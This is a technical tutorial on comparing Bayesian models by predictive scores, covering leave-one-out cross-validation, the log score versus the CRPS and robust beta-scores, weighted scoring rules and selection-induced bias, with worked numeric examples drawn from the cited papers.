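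The threshold of 4 summed nats corresponds to the following differences in MLPD.

| Observations | 4 nats in total, per observation |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 506 (Boston Housing) | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 |

A fixed threshold of 4 summed nats makes sense because the error from one redundant parameter has a standard deviation of about 1.41 summed nats at any sample size, so 4 is nearly three standard deviations. With $k$ redundant parameters, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2k}$, or 4.5 for ten, so a difference slightly above 4 is weak evidence when one model has many more parameters than the other.

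### Seventeen kinds of primate milk

Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, apply the warnings to a small data set on the energy content of milk in 17 primate species. One hypothesis holds that species with larger brains make richer milk. The four models are linear regressions that predict energy content from the share of the brain that is neocortex, the logarithm of female body mass, both, or neither. The model with both predictors scores highest.

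| Model | Difference from the best | Standard error | Probability of being worse | Same, with doubled standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass only | −3.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Neither predictor | −3.3 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Neocortex only | −3.7 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

All three comparisons trigger the warning for fewer than 100 observations. The differences are also below 4, and Vehtari and Bockting conclude that there is no practical or statistical difference in predictive performance. But the data don't rule out a practical difference. A total difference of 3.3 nats over 17 species is 0.19 per species, a factor of 1.2 in density. That would matter if it held for new species, but 17 observations are too few to tell whether it would.

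The result also depends on the details of the analysis. An earlier version by Vehtari (2025), under the same title, used different software and priors scaled to the data. In that version, the model with both predictors led the model with neither by 4.0, right at the threshold, with a standard error of 2.4.

The posterior distribution is clearer than the scores. In the model with both predictors, the 95% intervals for the coefficients are 1.1 to 3.7 for neocortex and −0.12 to −0.04 for body mass, and neither includes zero. The scores are less decisive because predicting a species' milk involves noise in individual outcomes as well as uncertainty about the coefficients. The two predictors are strongly correlated, and each helps only when the other is included.

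Neither trigger detects outliers, as Vehtari and Bockting show with reaction times of 18 people who slept three hours a night for a week. One model lets people differ in their average reaction time, and a more flexible one also lets them differ in how much they slow down each day. With normal noise, the more flexible model led by 14 nats with a standard error of 9.7, and the table contained no warning once refits had replaced the unreliable importance-sampling estimates. But a plot of the predictions revealed clear outliers, which had inflated the estimated noise. With heavy-tailed noise in both models, the lead rose to 45 nats and its standard error fell to 8.6.

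### Picking the best of many models

All the calculations so far concern two models chosen in advance. When an analyst compares many models and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck on these data. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, define the selection-induced bias as the LOO score of the chosen model minus its true elpd. They found it negligible for two models, but it grows with the number of candidates.

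To estimate how large a lead can arise by chance, they suppose that none of $K$ candidates is better than a baseline model. The estimated differences from the baseline are then like $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_K$. The largest of them is on average about

$$\sigma_K\, \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K - 0.5}{K}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 summed nats, the best candidate will appear to lead by the following amounts.

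| Candidates | Expected best, in standard deviations | Expected best, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 6.6 |

With 100 useless candidates, the best one would typically pass the threshold of 4. A paired test of the winner against the baseline doesn't correct for this, because its standard error doesn't account for the search.

The analyst doesn't know $\sigma_K$. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate it from the spread of the candidates above the median, since the upper tail determines the maximum. If the best observed difference is below the value the formula gives, they treat the candidates as equivalent in prediction. The method needs only the LOO scores the analyst already has.

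They tested the formula on simulated data sets of 100 observations, where each candidate was a regression with one predictor. When no predictor had any effect, the formula closely matched the average best difference over 100 data sets for each number of candidates. They then gave one predictor a real effect. With 100 candidates, choosing by LOO score was unsafe until that predictor's coefficient exceeded about 0.3, which means it explained about 9% of the outcome's variance. A predictor of that strength improves the total log score for the 100 observations by a little over 4 nats.

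The chosen model still predicted almost as well as the best available one in this simulation. The main problem was that its reported score was too high. The harm can be greater when the analyst makes many choices in sequence, such as adding one predictor at a time and keeping the best at each step, because the bias accumulates.

The formula assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normal, which is doubtful if many candidates share predictors. McLatchie and Vehtari offer a check on the upper tail for sets of at least ten models. If the check fails, they recommend methods that need more computation, such as nested cross-validation with the whole selection repeated inside each training set.

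When there are only a few models, Sivula and colleagues recommend comparing each one with the highest-scoring model, and averaging the models' predictions if none is clearly best. When there are many, they advise against choosing by cross-validation score and prefer projection predictive selection, in which the analyst carefully fits one large model and then looks for a smaller one that reproduces its predictions.

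## Can a few surprising observations decide the ranking?

Yes, because the log score has no lower bound, so one observation far out in a thin tail of a model's predictive distribution can outweigh all the others. Monte Carlo error is also largest for such observations, but they can decide the ranking even when the computation is exact.

Suppose that 99 held-out values come from a standard normal distribution. Model A predicts with exactly that distribution, and model B predicts with a standard deviation of 2. A scores 0.318 nats higher than B per observation on average, so it leads by about 31.5 nats. One more value at 9.3 cancels that lead, and it might be a recording error for 0.93. With 999 ordinary values, a value at about 29 cancels the lead. The log score of a normal forecast falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so the distance needed to cancel the lead grows only with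 the square root of the number of observations.

### Is the penalty deserved?

Economists, philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about this property. Selten (1998) objects in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000. The table shows how much three forecasts lose on average, compared with stating the true probability.

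| Stated probability | Average log score lost | Average Brier score lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0000008 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0151 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | ∞ | 0.000001 |

The three forecasts are almost equally good under the Brier score. Under the log score, an otherwise excellent theory gets the worst possible score if an event it gave zero probability happens once. Selten prefers the quadratic (Brier) score and derives it from a set of axioms. One axiom, which the KL divergence doesn't satisfy, requires the loss to stay the same when the true and stated probabilities are swapped.

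Defenders reply that such a theory deserves its penalty. An insurer who put the event's probability at 1 in 10 billion would charge a millionth as much to cover it as one who put it at 1 in 10,000. If the event happens, Bayes' rule shifts the odds toward the second forecast by the same factor of a million. McCutcheon considers the logarithm at least the clear favourite among scoring rules. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* examines how the three scores rank assessors once the outcomes are known, and concludes that the quadratic and spherical scores do poorly relative to the logarithm.

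The log score can also give a more powerful test. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the most powerful test between them uses the sum of the log density ratios, which is the summed difference in log score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, compared a standard normal forecast with a heavier-tailed one on standard normal data, and a paired test on the log score had close to the maximum possible power. The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong. In another of their simulations, with heavy-tailed data and two inexact forecasts, a test on a different score picked the better forecast more often.

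Whether a surprising value should decide the ranking depends largely on where it came from. Under model A, a value at least as far out as 9.3 has a probability of about 2 in $10^{20}$, so either the model or the value is wrong. If future data will contain such values, A's low score is a useful warning about its tails. If the value is a typing error, the ranking depends on that error. The log score is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to investigate the observation itself.

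### The continuous ranked probability score

The most common alternative for continuous outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(z)$ be the predictive probability of a value of at most $z$. For an observed value $y$,

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. At each threshold $z$ the forecast gives a probability for the event that the outcome is at most $z$. The squared error of that probability is a Brier score, and the integral adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds. Lower is better, and the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. For a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error.

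An equivalent formula needs only simulated outcomes. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

For a Bayesian model, the analyst simulates a new outcome from each posterior draw and averages the distances to the observed value. Half the average distance between pairs of simulated outcomes is then subtracted. For many standard distributions there is a closed formula, and Lerch (2020) presents software that computes it alongside the log score. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, it is

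$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\phi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative probability and density of a standard normal variable. The three held-out values from the opening section, with A predicting a standard deviation of 1 and B a standard deviation of 2, give:

| Held-out value | CRPS of A | CRPS of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
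| 4 | 3.44 | 2.91 |
| Mean | 1.46 | 1.36 |

B still wins under the CRPS, with 1.36 against A's 1.46, but by a smaller margin than under the log score, where B has −2.33 and A has −3.79. The value of 4 still decides the ranking, since A has the lower CRPS on the other two. As a value moves further out, B's CRPS advantage on it approaches but never exceeds 0.56, whereas its log score advantage grows without limit.

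The CRPS also avoids the problem of spikes on recorded values. In the earlier example with ratings from 1 to 5, the informed model has a CRPS of 0.12, and the uninformed model has at least 0.40 however narrow its spikes are.

### What the CRPS gives up

The CRPS isn't local, so a forecast can get a worse score than another that gave the outcome far less density. Suppose the outcome is 0. One forecast is an equal mixture of two normals with means 0 and 5, each with standard deviation 0.1. The other is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The mixture has 18 times the density at 0, but its CRPS is worse, 1.26 against 0.73, because half its probability is far from the outcome. Atmospheric scientists have asked for scores that credit near misses, as the CRPS does here.

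The two scores can also rank an overconfident forecast differently. In the earlier example with standard normal data, the log score ranked a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 behind one with a standard deviation of 2. The CRPS ranks the narrow forecast first, because its expected CRPS is 0.046 above that of the true distribution, compared with 0.092 for the wide forecast.

Averages of the CRPS depend heavily on the observations that are hardest to predict. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider two normal observations with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises the CRPS by 0.009 for the precise observation and 0.092 for the noisy one, but lowers the log score by 0.318 nats for both. In leave-one-out comparisons of spatial models, the average CRPS therefore depends much more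 on isolated locations, where every forecast is wide, than on those with many neighbours.

Dividing by a reference forecast's score seems a natural remedy, but the result is generally improper. Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS instead, for which higher is better:

$$\text{SCRPS}(F, y) = -\frac{E|X - y|}{E|X - X'|} - \frac{1}{2}\log E|X - X'|$$

It divides the error by the forecast's spread, so small errors of the same size relative to the true spread get the same penalty, whatever the observation. This isn't always desirable. For counts of disease cases by county, it would remove the extra weight that populous counties should have.

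### Robust scores

The CRPS limits how far one value can move a comparison between two fixed forecasts, but it changes the scale at the same time. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, keep the density and limit the penalty directly. Bregman divergences are a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, and the KL divergence is one of them. Each corresponds to a proper score. Choi and colleagues concentrate on the β-score,

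$$S_\beta(p, y) = \frac{p(y)^{\beta-1}}{\beta - 1} - \frac{1}{\beta}\int p(t)^\beta\, dt$$

where $p$ is the predictive density. As β approaches 1, this becomes the log score plus a constant. For β above 1, $p(y)^{\beta-1}$ falls to zero instead of minus infinity as the density vanishes. The integral lowers the score of sharply peaked forecasts, and without it the score would be improper. At β = 2, the score is the raw density minus half the integral of its square.

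The criterion uses the same score for fitting and for evaluation:

1. Choose β, and multiply the prior by the exponential of the summed β-scores, where Bayes' rule would use the likelihood. The result is a generalized posterior.
2. Average the model's densities over this posterior to get a predictive density.
3. Compute the β-score of each observation under the model fitted to all the others. An adapted version of PSIS avoids most refits.
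4. Average the scores, and prefer the model with the highest average.

One could also fit the models with the ordinary posterior and compare them by the β-score, but fitting and comparison would then have different targets. Choi and colleagues prove that if both use the same score and the densities are bounded, the selected model converges to the one closest to the truth in the chosen divergence.

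The next table shows which model leads on the three held-out values before and after the 4 is changed to a 10, with the forecasts of A and B fixed. Each row has its own unit, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Score | Largest value is 4 | Largest value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | B by 1.46 | B by 11.96 |
| Scaled CRPS | B by 0.34 | B by 1.23 |
| CRPS | B by 0.095 | B by 0.106 |
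| β-score, β = 2 | B by 0.005 | A by 0.004 |

Under the β-score, a value of 10 is so unlikely under both models that neither gets any credit for it, and A ranks higher because it scores better on the ordinary values. A value of 4 still gives B some credit.

Choi and colleagues tested the criterion on simulated data in which 80% of values came from a standard normal distribution and 20% from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. One candidate was a normal model with variance 1 and a centre estimated from the data. The other was a heavy-tailed model with its centre fixed at 3, which is wrong for most of the data. As the sample grew from 20 to 2,000 observations, the log score ranked the heavy-tailed model first more and more often. Setting β to 1.05 or 1.1 shifted the ranking towards the normal model.

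A standard normal forecast has an elpd of −11.3 on such data, and the outlying fifth accounts for −10.2 of that. The normal model is preferable only if the outlying values don't matter for the forecast's purpose. Otherwise the heavy-tailed model is the better choice, even though it is badly centred.

A second experiment used 85 growth rates of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* at temperatures from about 0 to 39 °C. Under the log score, a model made of two straight lines scored 16.09 nats higher in total than a smooth curve, with a standard error of 7.70. The smooth curve scored better at every tested β above 1. The three most influential observations contributed 21% of the total absolute difference under the log score and 5.3% at β = 2, compared with 3.5% if all observations contributed equally. Changing β also changes how the models fit the data, so the reversal doesn't come only from scoring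 the same forecasts differently.

The clearest case involves cuts and holes on shoe soles, which help forensic examiners match prints to shoes. The data were 625 marks on five soles, each divided into 11,472 locations. Two of the four models assumed that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground, and gave other locations a weight of $e^{-500}$. One mark in such a location lowered those models' summed log scores by roughly 500 nats, or 0.8 per mark. They lost on log score but won for every β above 1.

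This example supports both sides of the dispute, because the log score exposed a false assumption but the contact models predicted the other 624 marks better. Changing the model would also resolve the conflict. If the two models spread a total probability of 0.1% over the forbidden locations, the stray mark would lower the total log score by at most about 16 nats, and the change would lower the score on the other marks by 0.6 nats in total.

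Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of β values that includes 1, rather than optimising β, and interpreting a change of ranking as sensitivity to the choice of divergence. The integral is hard to compute for outcomes with many dimensions, and they advise caution with the standard errors. At β = 2, changing the outcome's unit from metres to centimetres divides every score by 100. This doesn't change the ranking of fixed forecasts, but it reduces the weight of the data relative to the prior by a factor of 100. For the same reason, observations with narrow forecasts count for more in the average, whereas they count for less in the CRPS.

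### Deleting outliers and scoring only extremes

A simpler response is to delete the outliers and compute the log score on the rest. If the analyst chooses them by looking at the outcomes or the scores, the comparison is no longer proper. Suppose the data are standard normal and the analyst drops every value beyond 2 in either direction. The remaining values have a standard deviation of 0.88, and a normal forecast with that standard deviation beats the true distribution by 0.015 nats per observation. With 1,000 observations before deletion, the total is about 14 nats in favour of a forecast with tails that are too thin. Deleting the observations on which one particular model did badly is worse, because it favours that model directly. Deletion is sound if it applies to every model and the reason doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a log entry showing that the instrument had failed.

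Keeping only the extreme values makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. After a financial crisis or a flood, people ask who predicted it, and forecasters who always predict disaster look best. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of those events, since false alarms are not penalized.

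Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each has its own mean $\mu$ and a variance of 2/3, and the outcomes as a whole are standard normal. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$. The unconditional forecaster always predicts a standard normal distribution. The extremist knows $\mu$ but deliberately adds 2.5 to it. Here are the mean scores, with signs set so that higher is better:

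| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% only | Censored likelihood, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.164 |
| Unconditional | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.204 |
| Extremist | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.205 |

The extremist wins on the top 5% of outcomes because selecting cases by outcome changes which forecast scores best. The selection amounts to multiplying the score by a weight $w(y)$. If the true density is $g$, the forecast with the highest expected score then has a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$. When the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best strategy is to predict that every outcome will exceed the threshold.

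The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model with changing parameters and volatility had a mean log score of −0.83 one quarter ahead, against −1.04 for a simple autoregression. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simple model scored better, with −1.63 against −2.02. For inflation, scoring only the quarters with the highest values made every model appear better at forecasting four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead.

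### Weighted scores that stay proper

An analyst who cares mainly about extremes can use the censored likelihood score, shown in the last column of the table. For values above a threshold $r$ it is the log density, as usual. For any other value it is the log of the probability that the forecast gave to being below $r$. With a general weight between 0 and 1, it is

$$w(y)\log f(y) + (1 - w(y))\log\left(1 - \int w(z) f(z)\, dz\right)$$

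where $f$ is the predictive density. False alarms now have a cost. Suppose that 5% of days are extreme, and that an alarmist gives them a probability of 50% every day. On an extreme day the alarmist gains 2.30 nats over an honest forecaster, but on each of the 19 ordinary days per extreme one the alarmist loses 0.64, or 12.2 in all.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) gives a general way to build such scores by adding a proper score for the probability of the region to a proper score for the shape of the forecast within it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes a related method that censors the forecast in the same way as the observation and then applies the original score. For the CRPS, the analyst can put a weight $w(z)$ inside the integral over thresholds. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) uses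 a weight that is 0 at the centre and approaches 1 in both tails. On the growth and inflation data, the weighted CRPS gave much the same rankings as the ordinary scores over all quarters.

Weighted scores don't make scarce data more informative. Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores were rarely more powerful than tests based on the ordinary log score. If the threshold where the weighting starts lies beyond every observation, the forecast with the lighter tail automatically scores better, whether or not its tail is right.

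Censoring is also a proper alternative to deleting outliers. The analyst fixes a limit in advance and scores any value beyond it by the log of the total probability the forecast gave to values beyond it. With a limit of 3 in either direction, the largest value in the three-value example scores −5.91 under A and −2.01 under B, whether it is 4 or 10. B leads by 0.99 in both cases. The outlier still counts as evidence about the tails, but how far it lies beyond the limit doesn't affect the score.

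### Checking a comparison for influential observations

Before reporting a difference in MLPD, the analyst should plot the pointwise differences between the models, for example against the observed values. The analyst can summarize the plot with the share of the sum of absolute differences that comes from the few largest. In the three-value example, the value of 4 supplies 85%. Recomputing the difference in MLPD without the most influential observations shows how much it depends on them, but the score on all the data should remain the main result.

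If the influential values are genuine, the next step is usually to try a model with heavier tails. If model A keeps its centre and scale but uses a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, it loses about 0.1 nats on each of the two ordinary values and gains 3.9 on the value of 4, so its mean score rises from −3.79 to −2.56. If the largest value is 10 instead of 4, this version of A has a mean score 1.90 nats higher than B's. Using heavier tails in both models can also make the standard error of the difference more reliable.

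A second proper score then shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of score. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) reports the log score, the CRPS, the censored likelihood score, and an interval score, which combines the width of a prediction interval with a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. The analyst should name the primary score before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick the one that favours their preferred model. If the log score and the CRPS favour different models, the pointwise plot usually shows whether the disagreement comes from a few tail values or from differences in the width of the predictive distributions across the whole data set.

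## Does a higher score mean a better model?

A higher MLPD is evidence that a model forecasts single new observations better, meaning that its predictive distribution is closer to the true one in KL divergence. It does not imply that the posterior approximation is more accurate, that the point predictions are better, that the model captures how outcomes vary together, or that the model is true, although readers of results tables often draw these conclusions. Each can be wrong even with unlimited test data and no outliers.

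### Accuracy of the posterior approximation

Many papers rank methods for approximating a posterior by their held-out scores. Deshpande and colleagues cite 16 examples, including Hernández-Lobato and Adams. They show that a less accurate approximation can score higher, using linear regressions where the exact posterior is available.

In their first example, Deshpande and colleagues simulated 100 observations around a line with slope 1. The noise variance rises with the predictor $x$, from about 1.3 at $x=-1$ to 2.3 at $x=1$, but the model assumes a variance of 1 everywhere. A simple normal approximation was very close to the exact posterior. They then multiplied its variance by 5, 10, 15 and 30, which moved it away from the exact posterior, yet the score on 10,000 test observations kept rising.

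| Posterior for the slope | 95% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.63 to 1.07 | lowest |
| Approximation with 30 times the variance | −0.29 to 1.99 | highest |

An analyst who picked the approximation with the highest score would not conclude that the predictor has an effect, though the exact posterior supports that conclusion.

The wide approximation scores well because its overstated uncertainty about the line makes up for noise that the model leaves out. The variance of a forecast is the noise variance plus the variance due to uncertainty about the line. The approximation's interval implies a variance of about 0.34 for the slope, and the intercept has the same variance, so the forecast variance is $1 + 0.34(1+x^2)$. At $x=0$ this is 1.34, while the true noise variance is 1.69 and the exact posterior gives a forecast variance of little more than 1.

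More training data can make the mismatch worse. Suppose the data are normal with variance 2, the model assumes a variance of 1, and the posterior for the mean is centred on the true value. With 100 observations, the exact posterior variance is 0.01 and the elpd is −1.91. A posterior variance of 1 gives the correct forecast variance of 2 and the highest elpd, −1.77. After a million observations, the best-scoring posterior variance is still 1, which is a million times the exact posterior variance.

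A higher score can accompany a worse approximation even when nobody inflates a variance on purpose. In a second example, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 500 observations from a curve using SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the parameter values an optimiser visits. The result depends on the optimiser's step size, which analysts might well tune by held-out score. Of the five step sizes first tried, the largest gave the highest score and the worst approximation to the posterior. Its 95% interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact interval ran from −1.96 to −1.79.

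The problem can also occur when the data model is correct. The third example has ten observations from a line with slope −2 and intercept −1, and the model has the right form and noise variance. Some approximations several times wider than the exact posterior scored clearly higher than it did, though the score fell when the approximation became wider still. The exact posterior was centred some way from the true parameters, and a wider distribution put more probability near them.

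This third case is weaker evidence than the other two. The prior has a correlation of 0.9 between slope and intercept, so only about 2.5% of its probability lies on values less plausible than the true ones. With ten observations, though, the prior typically shifts each estimate by less than half a posterior standard deviation, so noise in the outcomes probably mattered more than the prior did. If the parameters were drawn from the prior, the exact posterior predictive distribution would be the true distribution of a new observation given the training data, and no approximation could score higher on average. The example therefore shows that an approximation can score higher than the exact posterior on a particular data set, which is what an analyst has.

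All three cases arise because the score estimates how far a forecast is from the process that generated the data, whereas the quality of an approximation is its distance from the exact posterior. The two targets nearly coincide when the model is correct and the training set is large, because the exact posterior's forecast then approaches the process that generated the data. Deshpande and colleagues reply that nearly every real analysis uses a misspecified model, and that an analyst with almost no uncertainty about the parameters has little reason to compute a posterior.

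An analyst who wants only forecasts can reasonably choose the wide approximation, although a model whose noise varies with $x$ would be better. An analyst who wants to interpret the slope needs a different check. Deshpande and colleagues suggest comparing the approximation with long MCMC runs, or testing it on models whose posterior has a formula. They also mention simulation-based calibration, in which the analyst repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and fits the model, then checks that the drawn values fall evenly across the fitted posteriors.

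### Point predictions

Root mean squared error (RMSE), the usual measure of point predictions, depends only on the centre of each forecast. The log score also depends on the forecast's width and shape, so a model with less accurate centres can still score higher if its widths and shapes are better.

Deshpande and colleagues simulated 100,000 training observations whose mean equals the predictor, with Laplace noise of standard deviation 1. One model has the right mean but assumes normal noise. The other has Laplace noise but a fixed intercept of 0.45 instead of 0. On 395,000 test observations, the results were:

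| Model | MLPD | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Right mean, normal noise | −1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong intercept, Laplace noise | −1.389 | 1.025 |

The standard error of each MLPD is 0.002, and the 95% intervals for the RMSEs don't overlap, so both differences are real. The true distribution has an elpd of −1.347, so assuming normal noise lowers the elpd by about 0.07 nats, and using the wrong intercept lowers it by about 0.04.

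In their other example, the width of the predictive distributions decides the ranking. The data follow a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1. Deshpande and colleagues fixed the noise variance at 1.6 in one Gaussian process, which can represent repeating patterns. It recovered the wave, with an RMSE of 0.355. A second Gaussian process, with all its settings fitted to the data, scored higher even though it predicted values near zero everywhere and had an RMSE of 0.737.

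A rough calculation from the RMSEs explains why. A normal forecast with an RMSE of 0.355 and a variance of 1.6 scores about −1.19. A normal forecast with an RMSE of 0.737 and a variance equal to its mean squared error scores about −1.11. If the first model's variance had also matched its mean squared error, it would have scored about −0.38. The first model's noise variance needs correcting, but discarding the model would be a mistake because it fits the wave.

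Even a tiny KL divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate mean. For example, a forecast could be standard normal with probability 0.999 and otherwise centred on one million. On standard normal data it loses only 0.001 nats against the true distribution, yet its mean is 1,000. An analyst who will act on the mean should also compare squared errors. If the variance matters too, Deshpande and colleagues point to the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and variance. In the Laplace example it would favour the normal model, whose mean and variance are both correct.

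### Outcomes that vary together

The MLPD scores each held-out observation separately, so it does not measure whether the model predicts the right dependence between them. Model C is the earlier normal model, with a posterior variance of 3 for the mean and a noise variance of 1. Model D fixes the mean at 0 and has a noise variance of 4. Both predict any single observation with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 4, so their MLPDs are identical on every test set.

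When the two models forecast the average of 100 new observations, the standard deviation is 1.73 under C, because all 100 observations share the same unknown mean, and 0.2 under D. Anyone planning stock for 100 shops, or budgeting for claims on 100 policies, would make different decisions with the two models.

A joint score can tell them apart. It multiplies the densities of several held-out observations under each parameter value before averaging over the posterior:

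$$\log p(y^*_1, \dots, y^*_b \mid D) = \log \int \prod_{i=1}^{b} p(y^*_i \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

In the earlier example of joint scoring, C gave the pair (2, 2) a much higher score than (2, −2). D gives both pairs the same score, which is between C's two scores, so C will score higher on data in which neighbouring outcomes move together.

Joint scores for random groups of test observations are often uninformative in practice. Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) found this for regression models in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, because the separate forecasts almost entirely determined the joint scores and because randomly chosen test points usually lie far apart, so their predictions are nearly uncorrelated whichever model makes them.

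Their solution, the cross-normalised log-likelihood, removes the separate forecasts from the comparison:

1. Choose a reference model with reasonably good means and variances.
2. Use the reference model to find groups of five test points with strongly correlated predictions.
3. For each candidate model, keep its correlations but replace its means and variances with those of the reference model.
4. Compute the joint normal log density of each group.
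5. Repeat with every candidate as the reference, and average.

Suppose the reference model gives two test points mean 0 and variance 1, and the true correlation between the outcomes is 0.8. A candidate with the correct correlation then scores 0.51 nats higher per pair, on average, than one that treats the outcomes as independent. The size of the scores depends on the reference model, but Wang and colleagues found that the candidates' ranking was fairly consistent across references.

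They checked the measure on simulated data with known correlations, where it agreed well with how closely each model reproduced them. They then ranked seven methods from 0 (best) to 6 on eight real data sets. Bayesian neural networks fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient form of MCMC, had an average rank of 1.8, and deep ensembles had 1.9. Dropout came last with 4.7, although it did well on separate log scores, so an analyst who compared only MLPDs would have missed this weakness. The ranking varied by data set, and dropout came second on the naval propulsion data.

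Wang and colleagues also used each method to choose which additional observations to collect, aiming to improve predictions at known test points. They then made all the predictions with the same fixed model, so only the choice of data differed. Observations chosen using the methods with better correlations generally led to better predictions.

Scoring observations in larger groups captures more information about their dependence but leaves fewer independent scores. With 1,000 test observations, an analyst can compute 1,000 separate scores, 200 scores for groups of five, or one joint score, which provides no spread for estimating a standard error. The group size should match the decision. If the forecast is for a clinic's or a week's total, the clinic or week is the natural unit to score. Like the MLPD, a joint score measures closeness to the data-generating process, so it is no better at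 showing whether an approximate posterior is accurate.

### Selecting the true model

Model selection is consistent if the probability of choosing the right model tends to 1 as the data set grows. Jun Shao proved in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993) that LOO isn't consistent for linear models. Holding out a share of the data that also tends to 1 fixes this, so almost all the data is used for testing. Shao calls this "a somewhat shocking discovery" because it is the opposite of leaving out one observation.

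The two models for normal data from earlier sections show why it works. A fixes the mean at 0, B estimates it, and $Z$ is again the sample average times $\sqrt n$. If B's training average is $a$ and the test average is $b$, A's lead per test observation is about $a^2/2 - ab$. Averaging over all splits with $n_t$ training observations, and scaling up to $n$ observations, gives a total lead of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_t} - Z^2\right)$$

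B wins when $Z^2$ exceeds $1 + n/n_t$. This threshold is 2 for LOO and rises as the training share shrinks. The table gives the chance that B wins with 1,000 observations when the true mean is 0, so that A is correct, and when it is 0.06. When the mean is 0.06, B fitted to all the data predicts better on average, with a loss of 0.0005 nats per observation compared with 0.0018 for A.

| Training share | Threshold for $Z^2$ | B wins, true mean 0 | B wins, true mean 0.06 |
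|---|---|---|---|
| All but one observation | 2.0 | 16% | 69% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 15% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 8% | 57% |
| 10% | 11.0 | 0.1% | 8% |

Training on a tenth of the data almost never picks a useless parameter, but it usually misses a small useful one. The chances in the third column don't depend on $n$, so any fixed training share leaves some chance of error. For the comparison to be consistent, the training share has to shrink towards zero while the number of training observations still grows.

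No training share does best in both columns. Yang (2008) therefore distinguishes between using cross-validation to identify the best candidate and using it to make good predictions. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, similarly sorts selection methods into three classes. The first works in large samples if some candidate with a fixed number of parameters is correct, and the second works in large samples if none is. LOO belongs to the second class, along with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood of the fitted model. The third class is a compromise between the first two.

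### The dispute over leave-one-out

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, used this inconsistency to argue against testing scientific theories with LOO. Their first example compares a general law, such as "all ravens are black", with a rival model. Under the law, each observation conforms with probability 1. The rival model treats that probability as unknown and gives it a uniform prior. All the observations in the example conform to the law.

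After $n$ observations, the rival's leave-one-out probability for each observation is $n/(n+1)$, so the law's total log score is higher by $n \ln(1 + 1/n)$ nats. This difference never exceeds 1. The table compares it with the difference in log marginal likelihood, which is $\ln(n+1)$.

| Conforming observations | Law's lead under LOO | Law's lead in log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.40 |
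| 100 | 1.00 | 4.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.91 |

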